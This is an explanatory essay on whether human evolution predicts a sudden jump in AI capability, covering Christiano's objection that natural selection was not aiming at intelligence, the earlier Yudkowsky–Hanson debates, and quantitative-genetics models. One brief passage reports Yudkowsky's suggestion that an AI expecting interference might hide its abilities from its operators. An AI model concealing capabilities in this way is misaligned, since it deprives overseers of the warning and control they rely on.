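# Does human evolution predict a sudden jump in AI? The objection that natural selection was not aiming at intelligence

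## Why would anyone treat human evolution as evidence about AI?

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. People who try to forecast how abrupt it will be have no earlier takeoff to study, so they argue from other histories, such as the Industrial Revolution or the records of particular inventions. Human evolution, another such history, seems to favour a sudden takeoff, because humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans have built nuclear reactors.

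In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this comparison is much weaker than it looks, because natural selection and AI developers select for different things. Following the dispute requires a few terms from forecasting and biology.

### Fast progress and sudden progress

Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world's economies produce in a year. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute for general readers, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). That is just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

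Invented figures show how the test works. Suppose annual growth runs 3%, 6%, 12%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 70%, 100%. Output more than doubles from the start of the third year to the end of the sixth (1.12 × 1.20 × 1.30 × 1.45 ≈ 2.5), and first doubles within a single year in the eighth. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff, although the world economy has grown about ninefold in eight years. Now suppose growth sits near 3% and then leaps to 3000%, so that output multiplies by 31 in one year. This takeoff is fast because no four-year doubling came first. It is close to how Christiano describes the view he opposes, in which growth never stops at 30% on the way up.

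"Slow" is an awkward word for the takeoff Christiano expects. Richard Ngo points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that even Christiano's takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will think the term means powerful AI is far away, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Human evolution bears mainly on whether AI progress will be smooth or sharp. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, defines a jump, or *discontinuity*, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress far above its earlier trend. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of past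 progress. For example, it finds a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years in one series of ratings for chess programs.

Whether AI progress counts as a jump can depend on what is being measured. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper about a benchmark in a third-tier journal, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The AI's IQ tripled as usual in that second year, but anybody watching its effects on society would have seen a sudden change.

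World output is a measure with the same weakness. In an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a sudden takeoff, said he expected growth of about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. He thought regulators and other obstacles would keep useful but limited systems from showing up in the economic figures. If he is right about the obstacles, a takeoff could fail Christiano's test even if the machines' abilities had improved smoothly. The test is still useful because it is definite enough to bet on.

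### The comparison with chimpanzees

The inference from human evolution goes in three steps.

1. The human and chimpanzee lines split only some millions of years ago, and human brains are about three times larger than chimpanzee brains but similar in plan.
2. Humans alone built a technological civilization.
3. So a modest change in a mind may bring a vast change in power, and this could happen with AI too.

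The biology is well supported. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the human–chimpanzee split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The review *Emerging brain organoids* describes the human brain as an enlarged primate brain, about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The ratio of neurons (nerve cells) is nearly the same, since *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion for humans and an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, but *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and a normal primate balance between the cortex (the folded outer layer) and the rest.

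Most of the growth also came late. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara, 2025) dates the start of brain expansion to roughly 2 to 2.5 million years ago. The earlier *Australopithecus*, from which our genus emerged, had a brain about as big as a modern chimpanzee's. Brain size therefore hardly changed for more than half of the time since the split.

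Alexander compares this with the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period, which he treats as the start of animal evolution. Human evolution takes up a little over 1% of that time. If we scale the 500 million years to the history of AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, going from chimpanzee to human takes about a year. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and it is, since nothing links the two timescales, but it does show why people find the case alarming.

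A better version of the worry compares two steps of similar size. Alexander says the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human (the counts above make the human step closer to a tripling). He calls the first step "boring", but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. If AI behaves like this, developers could enlarge their systems many times with ordinary results, then enlarge them once more and get a far more capable system. Yudkowsky makes the same point with rough figures, saying that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have but less than 10% of the impact on their environment. His percentages are rhetorical, but the difference in impact really is much larger than the difference in brains.

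AI Impacts concludes more cautiously that evolution may have produced a jump in the *returns* to intelligence without a jump in intelligence itself. Humans may have succeeded more because groups share knowledge through language than because individual brains are superior. The worry about AI remains, because a small change that lets minds pool their knowledge would still have enormous effects.

Human evolution is a single case, and nobody can rerun it to see whether the leap was typical. But it is the only known process that started without minds capable of science and ended with them, so it would be odd to ignore it. Alexander reports that Christiano finds the analogy awkward for his own position.

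### What natural selection rewards

Natural selection is the process by which traits that help organisms survive and reproduce spread through a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* gives three conditions for it, from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in their environment, and parents pass the advantage on, at least in part, to their offspring. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, avoid starvation and leave more long-legged cubs, which do the same.

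*Fitness* is an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. *Selection pressure* on a trait is how strongly differences in that trait change fitness in a given environment. Long legs help a wolf that chases deer over open ground but might do nothing for one that lives on carrion, so the pressure on leg length can rise or vanish when the food supply changes, even if the wolves stay the same.

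Natural selection has no foresight or purposes, but writers on this subject often say, as shorthand, that evolution "optimizes" for fitness or "aims" at it. They mean that fitness is the *target* of natural selection, the quantity that the process rewards directly. When an AI is trained, the target might be a score on a task or the training loss, a number that measures the system's errors and that training reduces. A *by-product* is a quantity that changes only because it happens to be correlated with the target.

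Sober (2008), a philosopher of biology, illustrates the difference in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* with a child's sorting toy from one of his earlier books. The toy filters marbles through round holes. All the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour, so only red marbles get through. Sober says there is selection *of* red marbles but selection *for* roundness, because roundness causes a marble to get through. Redness is a by-product of selection that targets roundness.

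If the round marbles in the next batch are green, the output switches from all red to all green, even though the filter works exactly as before. Someone who had recorded only colour would see a sudden break and might look for a deep fact about colour to explain it, but there isn't one. In the same way, a by-product can change abruptly while the process that produces it continues steadily, and Christiano thinks this may have happened in human evolution.

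### The objection

Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave offspring. For most of their history, it hardly favoured skill at science, technology or building up culture, so those abilities could stay undeveloped for a very long time and then improve suddenly once selection began to favour them. AI developers aim for useful abilities throughout and will make an easy improvement when they find one, so the usefulness of AI should grow more steadily.

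Ngo named this the *changing selection pressures argument*. Alexander explains it with a company that, through some oversight, has no sales department. Its engineers design better and better products, but nobody tries to sell them. When the chief executive finally notices and sets up a sales team, the company goes from selling almost nothing to selling millions of units. An outsider would see a sudden, vast increase in the company's abilities, even though it had had good products for years. AI forecasters call this an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources that a missing ingredient can suddenly put to use. An executive would have to be unusually inattentive to miss so much revenue, and Christiano expects AI companies to be more attentive than that.

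Ngo identifies two premises that Christiano's argument needs. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along. If our ancestors were under steady pressure for the abilities that matter, and those abilities still shot up late, then neglect by natural selection doesn't explain the leap, and the comparison with chimpanzees is still evidence for a sudden jump in AI. The second premise is that AI developers will continually pursue whatever makes their systems more capable. This could fail because researchers overlook a simple and powerful idea for years, or because the scores they train on differ from the abilities they want. Either failure could leave room for a sudden jump in AI, even if Christiano is right about evolution.

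The question matters largely because it affects how much warning weaker systems would give. If progress is smooth, AI systems somewhat below human level will arrive before overwhelmingly powerful ones. Researchers can test how those weaker systems behave, and governments will have visible reasons to act. In that case, Alexander expects states and companies to compete messily, as usual, with many chances to influence events and nobody in control. If progress jumps, transformative AI may arrive while the conventional view still puts it thirty years away. Safety methods would then have to work the first time, without trial and error on a weaker version. A jump would also make it easier for one group to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, which AI Impacts gives as a reason for studying jumps.

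But smooth progress does not guarantee a clear warning. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI that expected its operators to interfere might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. People might then see a sudden jump even though the AI's abilities had grown gradually.

Ngo doubts that settling this dispute would change much in AI safety work, because Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect a much faster takeoff than most people do. They also disagree less than it seems from their exchanges, since Christiano, by Alexander's account, gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

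## What exactly does the argument claim, and where did it come from?

Several parts of Christiano's objection predate it. Some appear in the writings of Yudkowsky, who used them to argue for a sudden takeoff.

### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts ("foom" is slang for the burst of self-improvement). Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence of how hard it is to improve a brain. As a first approximation, he assumed that natural selection on animals worked with constant efficiency and constant resources. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, so he reasoned that improvements to the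 brain can't have been getting much harder to find. An AI that rewrote its own design would add a feedback loop that evolution lacked, and he expected such a system either to stall or improve explosively.

These timings are harder to interpret if the selection pressure on brains changed along the way. Yudkowsky acknowledged in passing that selection on our ancestors' brains could have accelerated over the last few million years, either through sexual selection or because brains had come to account for more of the variation in fitness. He also wrote that natural selection cannot look ahead. An improvement to the way evolution works will disappear unless it helps within roughly the next two generations, even if it would help enormously after a thousand. He made this point to explain why evolution so rarely improves its own workings, and didn't apply it to chimpanzees' lack of science.

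The closest he came in 2008 was *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue between two observers who wonder what the newly evolved humans might do. The Skeptic says that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so if humans can trade ideas, chimpanzees should manage it 95% as well. The Believer suggests reasons they might not, such as compound returns on learning in childhood, a critical threshold in the nature of thought, or a steep slope that only one lineage has started down. The Believer never gives the reason Christiano would have given, that natural selection had not favored chimpanzees that traded ideas.

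Hanson, who expected gradual change, discounted the human case for a different reason. He thought humans gained their vast lead over other animals mainly because useful innovations could hardly pass to other species. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them, and he expected AI projects to leak information too. This argument concerns whether one project can pull far ahead of the rest, so abilities could still jump in all projects at once.

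### Yudkowsky's report of 2013

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, took changes in selection pressure much more seriously. He asked what would follow if selection on brains had been a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus*. The total amount of selection within a species is limited, but it can shift from one trait to another, and he thought this had "almost certainly" happened among our ancestors. Armour matters a great deal when scorpions compete, while the better brain is more likely to decide a contest between humans. As our ancestors did more with their brains, their competition would have depended more on thinking.

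This is the same premise about changing returns that Christiano used five years later, but Yudkowsky was using it to answer a different question. He wanted to know whether each improvement to a brain had brought a smaller benefit than the last, which would make runaway self-improvement in AI less likely. Stronger selection might hide such a decline by accumulating many small improvements.

Yudkowsky replied that natural selection is bad at using small improvements. A new mutation with a fitness advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and if it spreads, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and needs about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to nearly 9,000 generations. So the mutations that built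 the human brain must each have given a fairly large fitness advantage. He concluded that heavier selection on brains would mostly mean that human minds are further from chimpanzee minds than the short time since the two lineages split suggests.

In a footnote, he also conceded that selection on brains had probably increased, perhaps by a lot. For that reason, he wrote, "we cannot strongly conclude" from the large gains between chimpanzees and humans that each improvement made the next one easier to find. This is quite close to Christiano's view that the human leap is poor evidence about intelligence itself.

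Yudkowsky also distinguished fitness from usefulness in one special case. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer, being slightly cleverer leads to disproportionately more offspring, but an AI that is slightly better at working out protein shapes gets no such disproportionate benefit. He used this only to slightly lower his estimate of how far the benefits of intelligence in evolution would carry over to machines.

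The real disagreement with Christiano comes a few pages later. Suppose engineers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky would be astonished if they then needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because natural selection covered the last stretch so much faster than everything before it. He acknowledged that the last stretch might have been unusually easy for evolution but not for engineers. He thought this improbable because nobody had evidence for such a convenient difference.

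Christiano argues that if natural selection spent hundreds of millions of years rewarding other things, easy improvements in the abilities that make humans powerful could have gone unused until very late. The last stretch would then look short in the fossil record, but for a reason that doesn't apply to engineers who wanted those abilities from the start. Yudkowsky had anticipated the shift in what selection rewarded, but not Christiano's use of it.

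### Two versions in two days

AI Impacts published its page on discontinuous progress on 23 February 2018, and Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on his blog the next day. Both argue that human evolution doesn't predict a sudden jump in AI, because natural selection had a different target.

AI Impacts calls the inference the argument from "hominid variation" and replies briefly that evolution was optimizing for a short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. By that standard, it is unclear whether humans are further ahead of their recent ancestors than those ancestors were of less sophisticated animals. Someone optimizing for human-style success instead could probably have made a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was recognizably humanlike but somewhat worse at everything. On this view, the missing steps between chimpanzee and human were always possible, but natural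 selection did not favor stopping at them.

AI Impacts gives the same answer to the worry that enlarging AI systems might suddenly bring large gains, as enlarging the ape brain did. It also gives an economic answer. If adding hardware is a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers will already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approach human level, because they would be unlikely to leave such an easy gain until the end. A jump would therefore require the opportunity for these gains to appear suddenly.

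AI Impacts also lists questions whose answers could change its view. One is whether individual humans are radically superior to apes on particular mental abilities, and whether evolution was plausibly optimizing for those abilities, even indirectly. Another is how much of human success comes from individual intelligence and how much from sharing innovations. These are factual questions about apes and people, so biological evidence alone could refute the objection.

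Christiano's version is longer and explains why natural selection would not favor something as valuable as science. He put it more bluntly in a short companion post, where he called the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one. Groups of humans can crush groups of chimpanzees, he wrote, but this is "almost a flukey side-effect" of the benefits to individuals that natural selection acts on. He also predicted that the AI one step below human level, the counterpart of the chimpanzee, will look nothing like a chimpanzee, because developers will have built it to be useful. He thought that anyone who had owned such an AI in 2018 would almost certainly have had a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

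In an interview with the podcast *80,000 Hours* later that year, Christiano said that a mind only as smart as a crow could conceivably outdo humans at science and engineering if somebody had designed it for that work. This surprised one reader of the interview, who had heard nearly the same claims from Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares *in favour* of a fast takeoff. They reasoned that if natural selection never selected strongly for general intelligence, people who aim for it may get it much earlier. The premise supports that inference too, because it suggests that powerful AI may need less than a human-sized brain. It leaves open whether the power will arrive gradually.

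### The argument in steps

Christiano wrote his argument as running prose, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. Laid out in order, with the subject of each premise in brackets, it goes roughly like this:

1. For most of our ancestors' history, as for chimpanzees today, being better at science, technology or accumulating culture did little for an animal's fitness. (Biology)
2. Natural selection cannot look ahead, so it does not favour a skill because distant descendants would profit from it. (Biology)
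3. Natural selection acts on individuals, while the gains from human intelligence fall largely on groups. (Biology)
4. The returns to a skill can change quickly as a creature and its environment change. (Biology)
5. A quantity that is not the target can therefore stay low while easy improvements go unused, and then leap. (Optimization in general)
6. A quantity that is the target all along tends to improve gradually. (Optimization in general)
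7. AI developers aim at usefulness all along. (AI)

The argument's weak conclusion is that human evolution gives us little evidence about whether AI will make a sudden jump. Its strong conclusion is that the usefulness of AI will probably improve smoothly.

Christiano says that chimpanzees were under some pressure for the relevant abilities, because their daily tasks overlap a little with what makes humans powerful. Without this overlap, he says, evolution would never have produced humans. For the argument to work, the overlap must be large enough for humans to evolve eventually, but small enough that simple improvements to chimpanzees could go unused for a long time.

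The claims about foresight and individuals are meant to explain how natural selection could keep neglecting culture, even though culture eventually let one species take over the planet. Christiano answers that eventual benefits have no effect on natural selection, and that an individual barely benefits from passing knowledge on to the next generation. Ngo is not satisfied with this answer, since animals do evolve some forms of altruism.

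The premise about developers covers the whole field of AI. Christiano concedes that a shift like the one in evolution often happens while a single system is being trained. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network's internal settings in many small steps to reduce its errors, and those steps can leave a skill undeveloped for a while and then start to build it. He thinks this doesn't happen to the research community as a whole. Presumably, if one team's training method fails to develop something useful, another team has a reason to pursue it.

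If the biology is right, the human leap need not reflect a threshold in intelligence. But that isn't quite enough even for the weak conclusion, because AI researchers might also overlook a valuable ability for decades and then notice it. Human evolution would then be a rather good guide to AI, since it would show what happens when a long period of neglect ends. To set the human case aside, we also have to believe that AI development won't include a similar period of neglect.

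A comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* emphasizes the same question. The commenter says there were of course simple changes that would have made chimpanzees better at culture, since otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. For the commenter, what matters is whether people will fail to find the equivalent changes to AI.

The strong conclusion also requires that whatever people pursue directly tends to improve gradually. Human evolution can't support this premise, since by Christiano's account nothing was pursuing the quantity in question, so the support has to come from the history of technology. AI Impacts reports that single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress seem to be rare on measures that people care about, and it had verified only around five. Christiano relies on the similar pattern that people can usually build a worse version of something before the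 real thing, and that the worse version usually has almost as large an impact. He names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

The biology still matters to the strong conclusion. If science and culture leapt forward while natural selection was steadily favoring them, that would be another exception, and it would be in the case most like AI.

### Where each conclusion appears

Christiano draws two conclusions within a few sentences of each other in *Takeoff speeds*. He first says that he doesn't think the example of evolution tells us much about whether his story of continuous change applies to intelligence. He then says that because developers will aim at usefulness directly, growth in usefulness is "much more likely to be linear". He seems to mean that progress won't jump, not that growth will literally be linear, since he expects it to accelerate enormously.

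AI Impacts calls the argument from human evolution weak for now and treats the larger question as open. It bases its low expectation of a jump on the record of other technologies, not on biology.

Christiano also used Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to explain how far the weak conclusion goes. He said that the more plausible his story about natural selection was in advance, the less we can learn about intelligence from the human leap.

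Suppose, for illustration, that before considering human evolution you give a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that intelligence has a threshold that would cause a jump even if someone pursued intelligence directly. Let *p* be the chance that, if there is no such threshold, natural selection neglected the relevant abilities in the way Christiano describes. If neglect would produce a leap about as reliably as a threshold would, then the leap had a probability of at least about *p* even without a threshold, so seeing the leap can multiply your odds by at most about 1/*p*.

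With *p* at one half, the odds rise to at most 1 to 2, so your 20% becomes at most 33%. With *p* at one tenth, they could rise to 10 to 4, or 71%. The limit is also higher if neglect doesn't reliably end in a leap. If it does so only half the time, the odds could reach 1 to 1 even with *p* at one half. So the objection can deprive the human case of most of its force as evidence, but only for someone who both finds the biological story likely and thinks it would produce a leap as large as ours.

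### How people received it

The argument changed minds before it got much scrutiny. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early response, singles out Christiano's treatment of evolution as an interesting development in the debate. When users of the forum LessWrong nominated the best posts of 2018, one wrote that the arguments in the companion post had "shifted a lot of people's opinions significantly". Another said they had moved strongly towards continuous takeoff, though "from a position of ignorance".

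Yudkowsky first responded in a 2018 comment on the AI Impacts page. He said it wasn't intuitive to him that "evolution wasn't trying to optimize for STEM ability" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) was an answer to the observation that our ancestors got better at it so quickly. He could imagine one detailed argument that might be behind the remark but didn't know if it was the intended one. His complaint was fair, because the AI Impacts version hardly explains why ability would jump suddenly if evolution wasn't selecting for it.

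In 2019 someone on LessWrong asked for rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, replied that his colleagues hadn't had time to write a full response and that nobody should take their silence for agreement. Lukas Gloor, who said he was no firm believer in a hard takeoff, offered some intuitions, including that a small advantage in learning can compound. Two schoolchildren might score 95% and 100% on the same test, but if the second is slightly more curious and better at choosing what to read, the two could be very far apart by the end of university. An AI just above some threshold for telling good information from bad might pull ahead in the same way once it could read the internet. Gloor said it wasn't evident to him either way whether such a threshold exists.

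A reading group that discussed *Takeoff speeds* raised another objection. They noted that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is also large, and that what evolution selects for doesn't seem to explain it. This objection looks weaker than they thought, because evolution never selected for skill at theoretical physics, so that skill could vary widely between people as a by-product of small differences in something else.

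Ngo named the argument in 2020 and complained that it had received so little engagement despite its influence. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* narrows it to the accumulation of culture, because early forms of culture are much easier to recognize in animals than early forms of science. Ngo then gave rough odds of 50% that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% that people will continually pursue all the simple, powerful changes to their AIs. The second condition is stricter than Christiano's argument requires, because the argument could still hold if people missed a few opportunities, as long as none was very large.

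Yudkowsky did not reply in full until 2021, in the exchange with Christiano that *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* traces back to *Takeoff speeds*. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by claiming that because evolution worked under different conditions, we should ignore what happened there and assume that AI will progress smoothly. This is a serious objection to the strong conclusion, but less serious for the weak one, which is only that the human case leaves us ignorant about whether AI will jump.

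## How can steady selection for one thing produce a jump in another?

Christiano's explanation of the human leap relies on the general claim that an optimization process can improve its target smoothly while some other quantity changes extremely fast. Yudkowsky complained in their 2021 exchange that Christiano never says which curves would produce this result, or how they would look if engineers did the optimizing. Quantitative genetics, the mathematics of traits that vary by degree, such as height, can supply some curves.

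### The response to selection

Suppose a farmer breeds only from sheep that are, on average, 5 kg heavier than the flock. If the heritability of weight is 0.4, their lambs will grow up to be only about 2 kg heavier than the flock, because some of the parents' extra weight came from better grazing or luck. Breeders write this as Δz = h² × S, where Δz is the change in the average from one generation to the next, h² is the heritability, and S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average.

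Evolutionary biologists mostly use an equivalent version, the Lande equation, which Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, call the key theoretical tool for studying how traits evolve:

Δz = G × β

G is the additive genetic variance, roughly the part of the variation in a trait that parents dependably pass on. The selection gradient, β, is the slope of relative fitness against the trait. If β is 0.001, an animal one unit above the average leaves about 0.1% more offspring than the average animal. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* explains that the two versions agree because h² is G divided by the trait's total variance, and β is S divided by that same variance.

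β measures selection pressure. If the environment changes, β can rise from almost zero to a substantial value, and the trait will evolve proportionally faster.

### How by-products move

A trait can also evolve without improving fitness. Many genes affect several traits, so selection on one trait can change others, which biologists call a *correlated response*. *Causation, not collinearity* gives an example in which complex habitats favour larger brains, and bodies grow larger as a side effect. Someone who compared only bodies and habitats might wrongly conclude that complex habitats favour large bodies.

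With two traits, the change in trait 2 has two parts:

Δz₂ = G₂₂β₂ + G₂₁β₁

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* calls these the direct and indirect components of the response. G₂₁ is the genetic covariance, which measures how much the heritable parts of the two traits vary together. If trait 2 has no effect of its own on fitness, β₂ is zero and only the indirect component remains.

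In an invented example, selection favours social skill with a gradient of 0.001, and G is 0.4, so social skill improves by 0.0004 units per generation. Inventiveness has the same G but no effect on fitness, and its covariance with social skill is 0.04, so it improves by 0.00004 units per generation, a tenth as fast. Then the environment changes, and inventiveness acquires a gradient of 0.001 too. It now improves by 0.00044 units per generation, eleven times as fast as before. Social skill speeds up by only 10%, so the change would barely show in a record of social skill.

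Correlated responses can be tiny in practice. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* estimates how far selection should have shifted the date on which wild red deer give birth. With the one-trait formula, births should have moved 1.45 days earlier over the study period. Also allowing for selection on the calves' birth weight changes the estimate to 1.41 days, a difference well inside the margin of error.

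Selection on one trait can also produce a large change in another, at least in simulation. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) simulated the evolution of brains in our lineage. In this model, a female's fertility depends on how many mature egg follicles she has, and survival doesn't depend on any trait, so selection acts directly only on follicle count. Adult brain size still increases from about 0.6 kg to about 1.3 kg, because genetic variants that give females more follicles later in life also give them larger brains. If the genetic covariance between follicle count and brain size is set to zero, brain size doesn't evolve.

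In this model, brains grow when females face more challenges alone, such as solitary foraging, and fewer with a partner, and when the benefits of further learning diminish more slowly. These changes alter the covariance between brains and follicles but not the direction of direct selection, so a by-product can increase sharply while selection keeps favoring the same trait. The model doesn't establish that real brains grew this way, since González-Forero left out any direct benefit of a good brain to survival, but it does show that brains can grow without direct selection on them.

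### A worked example

In the simplest version of Christiano's story, a trait's own gradient rises. In this example, the trait is cultural skill, meaning skill at learning from others and building on what they know. One unit is one standard deviation, a typical difference between individuals, and G is 0.4. All the numbers here are invented.

The gradient is 0.0001 for 200,000 generations, so cultural skill improves by 0.4 × 0.0001 = 0.00004 units per generation, or 8 units in all. Then the gradient rises to 0.001, and the next 8 units take only 20,000 generations. At 23 years per generation, the figure González-Forero uses for females, the first 8 units take 4.6 million years and the next 8 take 460,000.

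Extrapolating from the slow stretch would predict a gain of 0.8 units in the fast one. The other 7.2 units equal 180,000 generations of progress at the old rate, a very large jump by the kind of measure AI Impacts uses. But the gradient just happens to change at 8 units, and nothing special occurs in the animals' minds at that point.

Now suppose the gradient is 0.001 from the start. Cultural skill rises in a straight line, and there is no break in the trend.

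| Average cultural skill | Generation, if pressure rises late | Generation, if pressure is high throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 12 units | 210,000 | 30,000 |
| 16 units | 220,000 | 40,000 |

We can also check the other half of Christiano's claim, that progress on the target, here fitness, stays smooth. In the Lande equation, β is the rate at which the logarithm of average fitness rises with the trait. The trait moves by Gβ each generation, so log fitness rises by β × Gβ, or Gβ². Suppose selection is also improving disease resistance, with the same G and a gradient of 0.01. Resistance adds 0.00004 to log fitness every generation. Cultural skill adds 0.000000004 before its gradient rises and 0.0000004 afterwards. So when cultural skill starts improving ten times faster, fitness improves only about 1% faster.

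Natural selection could have produced a much sharper break than the one in the example. Kopp and Matuszewski think populations can usually sustain genetic change of up to about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, which is 250 times the example's fast rate.

Keeping G constant for 220,000 generations is a serious simplification, because selection uses up genetic variation, mutation replenishes it, and the covariances between traits evolve too. González-Forero used a different framework partly because the usual formula assumes negligible genetic evolution, which suits only short periods. But even if G halved when the pressure rose, the last 8 units would take 40,000 generations, still five times faster than before. The break would disappear only if G fell by about the same factor as the gradient rose.

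A constant gradient is unrealistic as well. In most of the models that Kopp and Matuszewski review, selection favours an intermediate value of a trait, and a population at that optimum stays there. If the optimum suddenly moves, the population closes the gap quickly at first and then more slowly. If the optimum moves at a steady speed, the population ends up following it at a constant distance. Chimpanzees might then have about as much cultural skill as selection favours for them, and that skill would stay level until circumstances changed.

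Kopp and Matuszewski report that long-term records of trait evolution are best described as stasis interrupted by bursts of change, a pattern that could arise when the trait value favored by selection shifts. Brain size in our lineage seems to have changed less abruptly, since *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* describes a gradual but accelerating rise relative to body size.

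Starting late might even make progress faster than starting early. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* compares evolution to a student who spends years on physics and then needs abstract algebra for research on general relativity. The student learns algebra much faster than a beginner would, so their algebra skill jumps suddenly while their physics skill does not. The commenter argues that leaving algebra until late was not an oversight, since the student was trying to learn physics. Studying physics also gave the student mathematical skills that helped with algebra, so the late start made the eventual progress faster, an effect the table leaves out.

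### Adding a threshold

So far the example has measured skill itself, but people who worry about takeoff care about what a skill makes possible. Suppose cultural skill is useless below 12 units and very useful above. This threshold would be a feature of the *capability landscape*, the relation between changes in a mind's design and changes in what it can do.

Thresholds of this sort exist in nature. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear pile, where each neutron sets off reactions that release more neutrons. A 0.2% increase in the average number of new neutrons each one leads to can make the difference between a dead pile and a reactor or bomb. At an average of 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 rounds, while at 1.001 they grow to about 22 billion.

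In the worked example, average cultural skill reaches the threshold of 12 units at generation 210,000 if pressure rises late, and at generation 30,000 if pressure is high throughout. Individuals vary, so the whole population doesn't cross at once. With ordinary bell-curve variation, about 2% of individuals are past the threshold when the average is 10 units, and about 98% when it is 14. That transition takes 10,000 generations in both histories, so high pressure from the start makes the jump 180,000 generations earlier but no more gradual. Weak pressure throughout would have made it more gradual, with the same transition taking 100,000 generations.

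Direct, steady selection prevents jumps caused by a change in what selection favours, but not jumps caused by the fitness landscape, such as those at a threshold. If the human leap came mostly from changing selection pressure, developers who aim at useful abilities all along can expect to avoid a similar leap, but if it came mostly from a threshold, they may reach that threshold sooner.

The human record is hard to interpret because both causes can operate together, as they do in the late-pressure history. Someone who could see only useful achievements, and not the underlying skill, would see almost none for over 200,000 generations and then many. They couldn't tell from that record whether the pressure had changed.

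Ngo asks whether evolution took a weird path through the landscape of possible minds or the landscape itself is discontinuous. To distinguish the two, Ngo imagines breeding monkeys by always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilization, and asks whether their progress would be much smoother than ours was. Ngo leans slightly towards no. The commenter who brought up the physics student says it would be, provided the breeders can reward early signs of intelligence or culture and not only civilization itself.

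If skill below 12 units yields nothing useful, breeders who reward only useful results have no reason to prefer a monkey at 8 units to one at 3. Selection therefore doesn't favor higher skill until some monkeys get close to the threshold. The high-pressure history in the table depends on something rewarding cultural skill long before that skill becomes useful. Human breeders could provide that reward because they can look ahead, but they would have to know which early signs to look for.

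Ngo also admits that the two explanations are hard to separate completely. Because a mind can change in many ways at once, a clever designer might find a smooth route around the cliffs in a landscape full of them, while a poor designer might make sudden, late discoveries even in a fairly smooth landscape.

### Reaching generality early

Christiano anticipated the threshold objection. He called the relevant ability *universality*, roughly a system's ability to keep learning on its own and, given enough time, become as capable as you like. He argued that designers will try to make early systems as useful as possible, so if universality is so valuable, they will sacrifice speed or low cost to get it. It will then arrive early, in systems that are still poor in other ways. People tend instead to imagine early AI as a handicapped human whose handicap shrinks until the AI suddenly becomes universal.

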